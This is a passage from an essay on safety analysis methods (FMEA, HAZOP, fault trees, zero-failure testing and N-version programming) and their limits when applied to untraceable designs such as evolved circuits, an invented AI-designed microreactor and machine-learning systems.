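None of Team 1's five highest-ranked failures was in Team 2's top five. For the 17 failures both teams listed, Team 1's RPNs totaled 1,165 and Team 2's totaled 4,518. Some hospitals act on every failure above a fixed RPN. With a threshold of 168, Team 1 would have had three failures to act on and Team 2 would have had 34.

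Shebl gives the overlap in failures as 17 per cent, counting 17 out of 100 entries. Since the shared ones appear twice among those entries, there were 83 different failures, and the overlap is about 20 per cent. The same figures allow a rough estimate of how many failures there were to find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Applied here, the method gives

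$$\hat N = \frac{50 \times 50}{17} \approx 147,$$

so the two teams together would have missed about 64. The calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that all failures were equally easy to think of. If some failures are hard for everybody to think of, the true number is higher.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber compared the two teams' worksheets with the trust's database of incidents reported from January 2006 to January 2009. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. Team 2 came close, with late doses among its top five.

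The scores also matched the database poorly. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. This is weak evidence against the teams, because incident databases miss most of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which a reporting system picked up only about 6 per cent of the harmful events that a review of patients' records found. Under-reporting could easily explain why the teams' scores look too high, but not why the teams failed to foresee the seven omitted doses that people did report.

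Better scoring procedures might narrow the gap a little. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that different ways of combining team members' scores ranked the same failures differently, and suggested that consensus may be best because it brings disagreements into the open. But both of Shebl's teams used consensus, and their results still differed widely even though it settled the arguments within each team. A hospital FMEA also takes about 96 hours of staff time, according to an estimate by Franklin, Shebl and Barber that Westgard (2012) quotes in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*

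This was one comparison of two teams in one trust, and engineers with drawings and failure records might agree more closely. But giving an antibiotic involves no hidden mechanism, and everyone on the teams could say what each step was for. An FMEA of an untraceable design would have these problems in addition to its own, except that analysts can start from the same list of failures. Two engineers who inject stuck-at faults into the same 100 cells will start with the same 200 rows, and neither will forget one. A general list of output failures has a similar advantage, since its first entry is usually "no output", which for a drug round means an omitted dose.

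### Does the method suit AI systems at all?

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that the mismatch is more basic, because FMEA and similar hardware methods depend on failures being random. Wear or radiation causes a component with a clear function to fail at a rate that engineers have measured. Software fails systematically. If two parts of a program can change the same variable at once, every copy has that fault from the start, and only a design change will remove it. The problem is worse in machine-learning models, because their designers decide how a model learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf adds that FMEA deals with defects in components, so it misses failures that emerge from the system as a whole. She would keep it for hardware, within a broader assessment that starts from a defined set of operating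 conditions.

Her argument applies to more than AI. Thompson's evolved circuit began to confuse nearby frequencies when he heated it, although none of its cells had broken. The failure came from the design, so no FMEA row of the form "cell stuck at 0" would have described it.

Others would rather adapt the method. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, keep FMEA but look for failure modes in new places, such as the links between a model and its tools, the model's stored memory, and actions it does not have permission to take. They also insist that calculating an incident rate requires a record of exposure, such as miles driven, hours of work or calls to a tool. Chambers (2025), in slides from Britain's Health and Safety Executive that do not necessarily reflect its policy, says that traditional methods miss risks such as dependence on training data, and proposes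 building a new method from those methods. The 30 practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed thought that FMEA could usefully structure their work on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, though these were first impressions and nobody had tried it on a product for the study.

Khlaaf is right about worksheets that list broken parts, and about RPNs built on component failure rates. She is less convincing about FMEA as a whole, since the kettle's open lid is a systematic failure too and fits into a worksheet without difficulty. The analyst only has to start from the function instead of the part. A systematic failure can also have a rate. Let $F$ be the failure region, meaning the set of conditions under which the design fails, and let $X$ be the conditions on a given occasion of use. Then

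$$P(\text{failure}) = P(X \in F).$$

The conditions that trigger the fault vary, though the fault itself is not random. Pan and colleagues want exposure data because people can measure how often these conditions occur. The rate depends on both the design and its users, so it changes when the product moves to a hotter country or a new group of customers.

To use the formula, though, an analyst must know $F$. For the kettle, $F$ includes boiling with the lid open. An analyst can deduce this from the steam tube, and a survey of kitchens would then show how often it happens. For the evolved circuit, an engineer could look up how often the inside of a machine reaches 43°C, but would know to do so only because Thompson had thought of holding a light bulb near the chip.

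## HAZOP when only the inputs and outputs are understood

A team carrying out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) would have reached Thompson's light-bulb test as a matter of routine, because "more temperature" is one of the prompts the team works through. In *HAZOP*, Pasman and Rogers trace the method to engineers at the British chemical company ICI in the early to mid-1960s and consider it the most important tool for finding the hazards of a chemical process.

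The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe the usual procedure. Five to eight people, including the plant's designers and its future operators, go through the piping diagram with an independent chair. They take one section, or node, at a time, usually a pipe or a vessel. The designer explains the node's design intent, which is what the node is for and how it should operate. The team then combines guide words with the node's parameters, such as flow, temperature or composition. The usual guide words are "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as" (something extra is present), "part of" (something is missing) and "other than" (something else happens altogether). For each sensible combination, called a deviation, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and decides whether the design needs to change. If a question takes too long,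 the chair gives it to a named person to settle after the meeting.

HAZOP assumes that a problem can arise only when something departs from the design intent, as Qi, Conmy and colleagues state in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. When a team cannot trace how a design works, it knows the intent of the whole but not of the parts.

### A microreactor with five ports

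A microreactor is a block with very narrow channels, often less than a millimetre wide, in which liquids react as they flow through. Suppose an AI system has designed one for nitration, the reaction of an organic liquid with a mixture of nitric and sulphuric acids, which gives off a lot of heat. The reviewers have the complete geometry, including channels that split, double back and end in small chambers, but nobody can say what any of them is for. The reactor and its numbers are invented.

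The block has an inlet for each liquid, an outlet for the product, and a coolant inlet and outlet. Its design intent is to take in 10 millilitres of liquid a minute at 30°C, convert at least 95 per cent of the organic liquid, and deliver the product below 40°C. The team can treat the whole block as one node and start at the acid inlet.

| Deviation at the acid inlet | Causes outside the block | Test to find the consequence |
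|---|---|---|
| No acid | Empty tank, stopped pump, closed valve | Stop the pump for a minute during a run, restart it, and record the product's temperature throughout |
| More acid | Wrong pump setting, faulty flow meter | Raise the flow in small steps to the most the pump can deliver |
| Less acid | Clogged filter, air in the line | Lower the flow in small steps |
| Reverse flow | The acid pump stops while the other keeps pushing, and a non-return valve sticks | Repeat with coloured water and look for colour in the acid line |
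| Something as well as acid | Grit, or metal from a corroded pipe | Add each likely contaminant to the feed |
| Part of the acid mixture | Somebody leaves out the sulphuric acid | Run with the incomplete mixture |
| Something other than acid | Somebody connects the wrong drum | Mix a few drops on the bench first, behind a screen |

All of these causes are in ordinary equipment, so the team can find them as it would for any plant, but it can't work out the consequences. If the acid flow to a conventional stirred tank stops, a chemist can say how much unreacted liquid will build up and what will happen when the acid returns. In this block, the unreacted liquid might wash out harmlessly or sit in a chamber until the acid returns. The team can't tell which, so it writes down a test to find out.

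At the product outlet, the gaps are in a different column.

| Deviation at the product outlet | Causes at the other ports | Causes inside the block | Consequence downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow while the pumps run | Somebody closes the outlet valve | Solids block a channel | Pressure rises until a relief valve opens or a seal leaks |
| Unreacted liquid as well as product | Too little acid, or coolant that is too cold | The liquids stop mixing properly | The leftovers react in the collection tank, which has less cooling |
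| More temperature | The coolant pump stops | A second reaction starts in a hot spot | The product may decompose in the tank |
| Coolant as well as product | None | A wall cracks between two channels | Water and strong acid mix and heat up |

The collection tank is ordinary, so the team can work out the consequences. But the entries under "causes inside the block" come from general experience of narrow channels. The entry "Solids block a channel" doesn't specify which channel, after how many hours, or whether a cold start makes a blockage more likely.

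Unknown causes take more testing to identify than unknown consequences. An engineer can find an unknown consequence by creating the deviation and measuring the result. The search for an unknown cause is open-ended, because the engineer has to run the block for a long time and under many conditions to see whether the outlet ever deviates.

Indirect tests can narrow the search a little. The channels hold 5 millilitres, so at 10 millilitres a minute the liquid should take 30 seconds on average to pass through. An engineer can inject a pulse of dye and time it at the outlet. If nearly all the dye emerges with an average delay of 27 seconds, only about 4.5 millilitres is flowing, and the remaining half a millilitre is close to stagnant. The team knows that liquid can collect somewhere in the block, but not where.

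Guide words also give only the direction of a deviation, not its size. An engineer who understands a reactor can usually say whether adding a little more acid would have a milder form of the same effect as adding a lot more. A team that doesn't know the mechanism has no grounds for assuming that it would. A 10 per cent increase might be harmless, 20 per cent might push liquid into a stagnant chamber, and 30 per cent might flush the chamber out again. The tests in the table therefore go up in small steps.

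Some answers need no account of the channels. If $Q$ is the total flow, $c$ the amount of organic liquid in each litre of it, and $q$ the heat from each mole that reacts, the intended reaction can release heat in steady running at no more than

$$P = Q\,c\,q = 0.01\ \tfrac{\text{L}}{\text{min}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{mol}}{\text{L}} \times 130\ \tfrac{\text{kJ}}{\text{mol}} = 1.3\ \tfrac{\text{kJ}}{\text{min}} \approx 22\ \text{W}.$$

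This limit helps the team size the cooling, but it does not bound local temperatures. If a channel doubles back so that hot product warms the incoming liquid, one spot can get much hotter than the average. The team may never find such a spot by applying the guide words at the outlet, because the liquid can cool before it leaves. The 5 millilitres inside can do only limited damage, which an enclosure could contain. The collection tank may hold many litres, so the worst accident the team has found would probably happen outside the part that nobody understands.

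Turning a question into an experiment is already normal HAZOP practice. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes the analysis of a plant at the Danish company Grindsted Products. Questions from the analysis led to laboratory tests of the main reaction. These tests helped the team realise that the pressure during a failure could be higher than anyone had expected, and the company added a pressure gauge. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981) argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which remain uninvestigated. A worksheet that lists pending tests at least meets that requirement, as long as nobody mistakes a pending test for a safeguard.

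### Drawing nodes inside the block

Since the reviewers have the full geometry, they could divide the block into smaller nodes, but they would need someone to say what each node is for. A simulation might show that a certain channel normally carries 0.3 millilitres a minute, and the team could define "more flow" as anything above that. They would still not know whether a higher flow departs from the design intent. If the flow doubles, the channel may be failing, or it may be keeping the outlet steady as the pump pressure changes.

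Taylor and colleagues instead defined their nodes by a physical rule. Each node was a "volume", meaning a space that somebody could close off from the others and in which mass or energy could accumulate. The distillation unit had seven. Reviewers can apply this rule without knowing what each part is for, and the team found many hazards with it. But it would not divide the microreactor much further. There are no valves inside the block, so the rule gives one volume for the reacting liquids and another for the coolant.

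The physical rule also had a drawback at Grindsted, where Taylor and colleagues report that their HAZOP largely overlooked the purpose of control devices and instruments. The plant had two valves where one would do, and nobody questioned this until a later analysis went through the operating procedure step by step. They concluded that designers should document the purpose of each volume, control device and operating step, but nobody can do this for the inside of an untraceable block.

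A team could divide the block into 100 equal cubes. With three parameters and seven guide words, the worksheet would have up to 2,100 rows and look thorough. But if two streams mix by splitting and rejoining across four cubes, no row would list "the liquids fail to mix", because no single cube does the mixing. Heat would also pass through the metal between channels that have no connection on the drawing. Thompson's two unconnected cells caused the same problem in the FMEA worksheet.

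Arbitrary nodes would not restore the repetition that makes an ordinary HAZOP more reliable, either, because the team would meet the same unanswered question in each of the 100 cubes. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues point out in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that the same chain of cause and consequence comes up several times as a team moves along a plant, which gives the team another chance to notice a hazard. For example, a team that misses low flow as a consequence at the pump may notice it as a cause at the tank.

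Reviewers can add useful internal nodes later if somebody works out part of the mechanism. Once Thompson and Layzell knew that section C of their circuit held the output steady, a team could have applied "no" to that function and asked what would follow. Thompson and Layzell found the boundary of section C by analysing the circuit, and dividing the chip into equal squares could not have revealed it.

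### How much a HAZOP finds on an understood plant

Comparing a HAZOP of the microreactor with a perfect list of hazards would be unfair, because teams don't produce such lists even for ordinary plants. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, used real events to test HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (which looks for possible mistakes in each step of an operating procedure) and the management oversight and risk tree (which also covers failures of management). They collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a database. They then judged which factors behind each event the methods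 would have identified in an analysis of the whole plant.

Their combined figure for the four methods was 55 per cent, with 66 per cent for factors in the physical plant, 49 per cent for human factors, and 33 per cent for management and information. Maintenance errors, misdiagnosis of the state of the process, and design errors were the hardest to identify. These figures are judgements about analyses that nobody had carried out, and hindsight may have made them generous. The difficulty with design errors is a bad sign for untraceable designs, because their reviewers have no explanation to check for mistakes.

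HAZOP did better in Suokas's own experiments, which Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) summarise in *Measuring Hazard Identification*. It found 89 per cent of the hazards in the experiment that the method is meant to look for (its coverage) and 71 per cent of the hazards in accident reports (its validity). Separate analysts agreed completely on the hazards in only one of three experiments. Agreement fell as low as 50 per cent when the comparison also included events and lasting conditions that could lead to an accident.

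Caseley and colleagues also compared the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply vehicle-mounted equipment to Britain's Ministry of Defence. Both used HAZOP together with checklists and past experience. Halfway through the project, their lists had only 22 of 56 hazards in common, but by the end they had 35 of 46 in common. The contractors gave the same severity to only 23 of those 35. The final lists agree far better than those of Shebl's two hospital FMEA teams, although the contractors had much longer to work on them.

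At Grindsted, Taylor and colleagues could follow a single plant from its drawings to its first runs. They defined completeness in two ways, which in symbols are

$$C_1 = \frac{n_{\text{found}}}{n_{\text{all}}}, \qquad C_2 = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{found}} p_i L_i}{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{all}} p_i L_i},$$

where $n$ counts the possible sources of risk, $p_i$ is how often source $i$ causes a loss, and $L_i$ is the size of the loss. A team that finds nine splash hazards and misses one explosion scores 90 per cent on $C_1$ and perhaps close to zero on $C_2$. They also defined discrimination as the share of identified risks that turn out to be real. A long list can be complete and still discriminate badly. Pasman and Rogers report that in one early attempt to automate HAZOP with fixed rules, only 10 to 30 per cent of the scenarios were correct and useful.

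The HAZOP of the distillation unit took a day and led to 12 changes. An action error analysis then listed 23 more, two of which the team later deleted. By that crude count, the HAZOP accounts for about a third of the changes. The HAZOP was at a disadvantage because nobody had written the operating procedures when the team met, and several of the later changes concerned procedures. A third check, against a list drawn from about 2,000 accident histories, took 20 minutes and revealed another hazard.

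The team still listed 20 problems during final checks and commissioning. Many were routine, such as leaking flanges and a display that nobody could read in sunlight. One was serious because a single fault in the controller's output circuits could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation kettle at any time and release boiling methanol. The team had noticed the general problem months earlier, but had worded the action sheet ambiguously, and some partial fixes had made the problem look solved. The same could happen to the microreactor team, because its worksheet would consist largely of actions for somebody to complete later.

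The team found the methanol fault by "a simple check of the boundary" of the plant, and a team can also check the boundary of a design whose workings it cannot trace. Although the engineers understood the plant, they needed to run it to discover that the residue slowly scummed, which stopped workers from filling the drums in one go. Even after seeing the scumming, the engineers could hardly explain it.

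A result from Grindsted suggests that printing common causes on the forms could help fill the blanks under "causes inside the block". When the team analysed similar equipment for an earlier version of the plant, it recorded 9 disturbances and made 2 changes. On the distillation unit, it used forms with common causes printed on them, and recorded 19 disturbances and made 12 changes. The team had also gained practice by then, so the forms may not explain the whole increase. But a printed list of the ways narrow channels clog, crack and corrode would take almost no work to prepare.

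### Adaptations for learning systems

Engineers have already adapted HAZOP to equipment whose workings do not appear on a piping diagram. The New South Wales Department of Planning recommends a separate computer HAZOP (CHAZOP) for complex control systems, because a single failed circuit card can disable several controls and readings at once. Machine learning is a harder case because engineers can read every number in a trained network without finding a design intent for any of them.

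Qi and colleagues propose a three-level version of HAZOP and apply it to an underwater vehicle that must find and enter a dock, using a neural network to recognise objects in camera images. At the system level, they use HAZOP in much the usual way, and the analysis doesn't depend on how the network works. For example, applying the guide word "no" to the camera data gives an erratic trajectory, and the safeguards include an acoustic guidance system and keeping a safe distance when the vehicle is uncertain.

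The next level covers how people made the network. Its nodes include data collection, labelling and the choice of training settings, and the guide words take on new meanings. "Less" means too little data, and "part of" means an incomplete definition or setting. This gets round the missing design intent because each step in making a network has a purpose, even if no part of the finished network does. The final level covers the inside of the network, with nodes such as "feature extracting" and "object detection". These are broad stages that engineers can name in advance, so a team using them still cannot say what an individual unit is for.

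In his proposal for the Health and Safety Executive, Chambers adds guide words such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift" to HAZOP and applies them to a driverless factory cart whose steering and speed depend on a "black-box" AI. In one row of the table, the cart mistakes a reflective floor for open space, possibly because of glare or a sensor that has gone out of calibration. Both causes are outside the AI, and an engineer can test for them. In another row, the cart fails to respond properly to an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles, and the causes are limited exposure to new situations and overfitting to known data. These causes give the engineer little idea of which arrangements to test.

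The original words, such as "no", "more" and "other than", apply to any stated intent, including that of a machine nobody has built before, whereas new ones such as "drift" and "overconfidence" name faults that people have already seen in AI systems. Wu and Lind (2017) describe the same trade-off in *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP*. Analysts can use methods based on past experience without detailed knowledge of how a plant behaves, but may struggle to identify hazards that nobody has met before.

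The evidence for both adaptations is thin. Qi and colleagues illustrate theirs with a single case, which they worked through themselves, and cover only the vehicle's perception. Chambers labels his worksheets "conceptual", leaves out hardware faults, and gives no results from a real cart. His case study shows only that the worksheets can be filled in, though he describes it in his slides as practical evidence for the approach. Neither proposal has a figure comparable to the 71 per cent for ordinary HAZOP. Producing one would require comparing the analysis with incidents that the analysts had not seen.

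Analysing how people made a design could still help with the microreactor, although it contains no AI. The AI system that designed the block worked from a simulator, a score and a set of test conditions, and people chose each of these for a reason. The team could apply the guide word "part of" to the test conditions and ask whether the simulations included startup and shutdown. It could apply "other than" to the intended shape and check for metal powder left in the channels after printing.

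## Fault trees with a branch that cannot be developed

A fault tree starts from the accident, called the top event, whereas FMEA starts from a broken part and HAZOP from a deviation. In *Fault Tree Handbook*, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) advise finding only the immediate causes of each event, then the immediate causes of those, until the tree reaches failures of single components.

Gates join the levels of the tree. An AND gate means that all the lower events must happen for the upper one to happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. A branch can end in a basic event, such as a broken spring, which needs no further explanation, or in an undeveloped event, drawn as a diamond, whose causes the analyst has not worked out.

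Here is a tree for the kettle, with invented probabilities for each boil when nobody is in the kitchen.

- **The element stays on after the water has boiled away** (AND gate)
  - The steam thermostat does not disconnect the supply (OR gate)
    - Its contacts stick: 1 in 100,000
    - Somebody leaves the lid open: 1 in 100
    - Somebody overfills the kettle: 1 in 1,000
  - The dry-boil cut-out fails: 1 in 10,000

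A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of these lowest events that is enough to cause the top event. This tree has three, and each pairs one of the thermostat's problems with a failed cut-out. The probabilities combine by two rules:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A), \qquad P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B).$$

If $A$ and $B$ are independent, $P(B \mid A)$ equals $P(B)$. If both are rare, the last term is small enough to ignore. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives this simplification as one reason for analysing failure instead of success, since most failure probabilities are below 0.1.

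The thermostat's branch adds up to 0.01101, and multiplying by 0.0001 for the cut-out gives about 1.1 in a million. The open lid accounts for 91 per cent of that. On these numbers, a lid that closes itself would reduce the risk far more than better contacts would.

### A branch that stops at the tone circuit

Suppose people have to enter the machine whose remote stop control is built on Thompson's evolved circuit to clear jams. The operator sends "stop" and walks in. As a second protection, a light barrier at the entrance cuts power to the motor when someone crosses it.

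- **The machine moves while somebody is inside** (AND gate)
  - The circuit's output stays at "run" after the operator sends "stop" (undeveloped event)
  - The light barrier does not cut the supply (OR gate)
    - The sensor misses the person: 4 in 10,000
    - The contacts in the supply weld together: 6 in 10,000

The light barrier's branch is complete and gives one failure in 1,000 entries. The circuit's branch stops at a wrong "run" because nobody can name the immediate causes of that event.

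The tree is still useful. Both minimal cut sets contain the circuit's failure and a failure of the light barrier, so if the circuit fails, the light barrier is the only outside protection against an injury. If the machine also had a rear hatch with no barrier, the tree would gain a cut set containing the circuit's failure and somebody using the hatch.

The tree doesn't show which combinations of faults inside the circuit produce a wrong "run". One stuck cell might be enough, or it might take three. Adding an OR gate under the diamond, with "a cell fails", "the design is wrong" and "the surroundings are unsuitable" beneath it, wouldn't show these combinations either. As Vesely and colleagues explain, the inputs to an OR gate are never the causes of its output, only more specific versions of it. An AND gate does show how separate faults act together as a cause, but nobody can draw one for the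 inside of this circuit.

The blank can also hide a problem in the rest of the tree. Suppose that a hot cabinet, $H$, can upset the circuit and the light barrier at the same time. Write $R$ for everything else that can upset the circuit and $W$ for everything else that can upset the barrier. Then the top event is

$$(H \text{ or } R) \text{ and } (H \text{ or } W) \;=\; H \text{ or } (R \text{ and } W).$$

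Heat ($H$) alone is now a minimal cut set, although every cut set in the drawn tree is a pair. If the analyst had been able to develop both branches, $H$ would have appeared in each, and any fault tree program would have found this cut set.

Under NASA's rule, analysts should keep developing a fault tree until they have covered the dependencies between systems or reached events with failure data, whichever is lower in the tree. Testing can supply failure data for an untraceable design, but it doesn't identify everything the design's failures have in common with those of other equipment.

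### A number from tests without a failure

If a design fails with probability $p$ on each demand, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 clean tests the bound is 0.003. If the true probability were higher than that, fewer than one in 20 such series of tests would come out clean. The true probability may be much lower, or even zero.

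The engineer can set this bound without knowing how the mechanism works, but the tests have to be a random sample of real use. Sending "stop" 1,000 times on one spring afternoon samples only one temperature and one supply voltage. Somebody also has to notice every failure, including a flicker too short to see. Finally, the design has to stay the same. A bound from one of Thompson's chips would not cover another chip, or the same chip after ten years of ageing.

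The formula also assumes that no test has failed. If a test fails and an engineer repairs the design, the count must restart, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. With an untraceable design, nobody knows what to repair. The obvious remedy is to run the search again, but that produces a new design with no test record.

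Whether $3/n$ is good enough depends on the reliability being claimed. Civil aviation has asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that rate, there is about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test such a claim. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, one copy on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies would run for 114 years. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't make testing practical either. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would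 have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day needs 1.32 years of testing to support the same claim. They consider the exception of little use for real-time software such as flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second. It suits the stop control better, because people enter the machine only a few times a day and a test like Thompson's takes five seconds.

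| Bound on failures per demand | Clean tests needed | Time at 5 seconds a test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 42 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 174 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 475 years |

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by treating probability as a degree of belief. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for $t_0$ hours without failure, the chance that it survives another $t$ hours is

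$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. An observer can conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the system's median life is a million hours only if they essentially believed it before the test.

Engineers usually get such prior confidence from a well-understood theory of how the product works, or from its resemblance to earlier products. Reviewers have no such theory for an untraceable design, but resemblance can provide weak support if the same search program has produced good designs before. Littlewood and Strigini give the probability of another success after $n$ successes in $n$ attempts as $(n+1)/(n+2)$, again for an observer who starts with no opinion. After ten good designs, the chance that the next one falls short would still be 1 in 12, far too high to support a claim of one in a million.

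Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. They reject a common reading of their earlier work, that nobody can ever demonstrate better than about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Cheap computers now allow very long series of simulated tests, so the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment is right. That doubt would have been decisive for Thompson's circuit, because the simulated circuit never distinguished the tones. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic and argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

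### Multiplying two failure probabilities

A common way around these limits is to rely less on the design and add separate protection. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which an analyst could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reduction in risk has to come from other equipment.

For the stop control, 1,000 clean tests give the circuit a bound of 0.003, and the light barrier fails once in 1,000 entries. If the two are independent, the tree gives

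$$0.003 \times 0.001 = 0.000003,$$

or 3 accidents in a million entries. It would take a million clean tests to show that directly.

Now suppose that a tenth of the barrier's failures come from a cause that also makes the circuit fail, such as the hot cabinet. With $p = 0.003$ for the circuit, $q = 0.001$ for the barrier and $\beta = 0.1$ for the shared fraction,

$$P = \beta q + (p - \beta q)(1-\beta)\,q \approx 0.0001 + 0.0000026 \approx 0.0001.$$

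The total is about 1 in 10,000, roughly 34 times the first answer. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it happens in ordinary hardware too. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

More testing of the circuit hardly helps at first. Ten times as many tests without a failure would reduce $p$ to 0.0003 but lower the total by only 2 or 3 per cent, because nearly all of the total comes from the shared cause. The original 1,000 tests probably missed that cause, because it arises once in 10,000 entries and a random sample of 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of not including it.

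An analyst who knows nothing about the dependence can still set an upper limit on how often both protections fail, because they cannot fail together more often than the better one fails alone. Here that limit is 0.001. It is safe to use, but it is no lower than it would be with only the better protection.

To do better, the analyst needs the probability that the barrier fails given that the circuit has failed. Vesely and colleagues recommend wording the second input to an AND gate this way when one failure affects the other. But if the circuit has passed every test, there have been no failures during which to check the barrier. An engineer can force the circuit's output to "run" and push a dummy through the beam, which shows that the barrier can stop a moving machine. This test doesn't show whether the barrier works in the conditions that would make the circuit fail by itself, because nobody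 knows those conditions.

Starting from the barrier is more productive. The barrier is ordinary equipment, so an engineer can list what makes it fail, such as heat, low voltage, dirt on the lens and worn contacts, and then expose the circuit to each condition that could plausibly reach it. Heat would be near the top of the list, since Thompson found, using a light bulb, that the circuit misbehaves at 43°C. This method looks for shared causes only among those listed for the barrier, but it needs only one of the two protections to be traceable.

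### Whether two untraceable designs can back each other up

If the backup is another evolved circuit, neither circuit has such a list. The two might still make a good pair if they fail on different occasions. The best evidence comes from software, where separate programmers write versions of a program from one specification, and the versions vote on each answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal of this method to 1978. The method was used mostly in safety-critical systems because of its cost, but language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started experimenting with it again.

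Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening object. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

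The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

The results vary enormously from pair to pair. The programs below are numbered as in the experiment, and the last column is the product of the two individual failure rates.

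| Virginia program and its failures | Irvine program and its failures | Failures together | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 8: 323 | No. 20: 936 | 323 | 0.3 |
| No. 3: 2,297 | No. 20: 936 | 325 | 2.2 |
| No. 6: 1,149 | No. 22: 9,656 | 15 | 11 |
| No. 3: 2,297 | No. 21: 92 | 0 | 0.2 |

Program 20 failed every time program 8 did, so it would have been useless as a backup for program 8. Programs 6 and 22 failed together about as often as they would by chance. All of these programs had passed their acceptance tests, and it took a million more tests to show which pairs could usefully back each other up.

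Some of the shared faults were the same mistake. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. But programs also failed together because of faults that had nothing obvious in common. Littlewood and Strigini explain how this can happen even if the programmers really do work independently. Some inputs are harder than others. If $\theta(x)$ is the chance that a newly written program fails on input $x$, the chance that two separate programs both fail on a random input is

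$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent, and the second is never negative. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each program fails once in 1,000 inputs, and two programs fail together once in 10,000, 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

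The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and several of his former students objected to the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the student programmers had followed no proper development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that such small programs left little room for variety. The critics' own experiment had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

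Knight and Leveson reply that the critics counted identical faults in their experiment and never tested whether failures coincided. They also argue that the critics' 64-page specification dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less freedom than those in Knight and Leveson's experiment had. A later study of 20 programs from a NASA project, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, took part, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

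The objections about method are reasonable. Professional teams might make fewer common mistakes, and Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend to other programs. But neither point justifies assuming independence, and Butler and Finelli add that testing could not establish it for very reliable systems. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure. An analyst who then assumed independence would underestimate the risk of joint failure several hundredfold.

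In the experiment, voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate to 0.00004, about 17 times lower than that of a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly 0.000001, so multiplying their individual failure probabilities would have greatly underestimated the risk.

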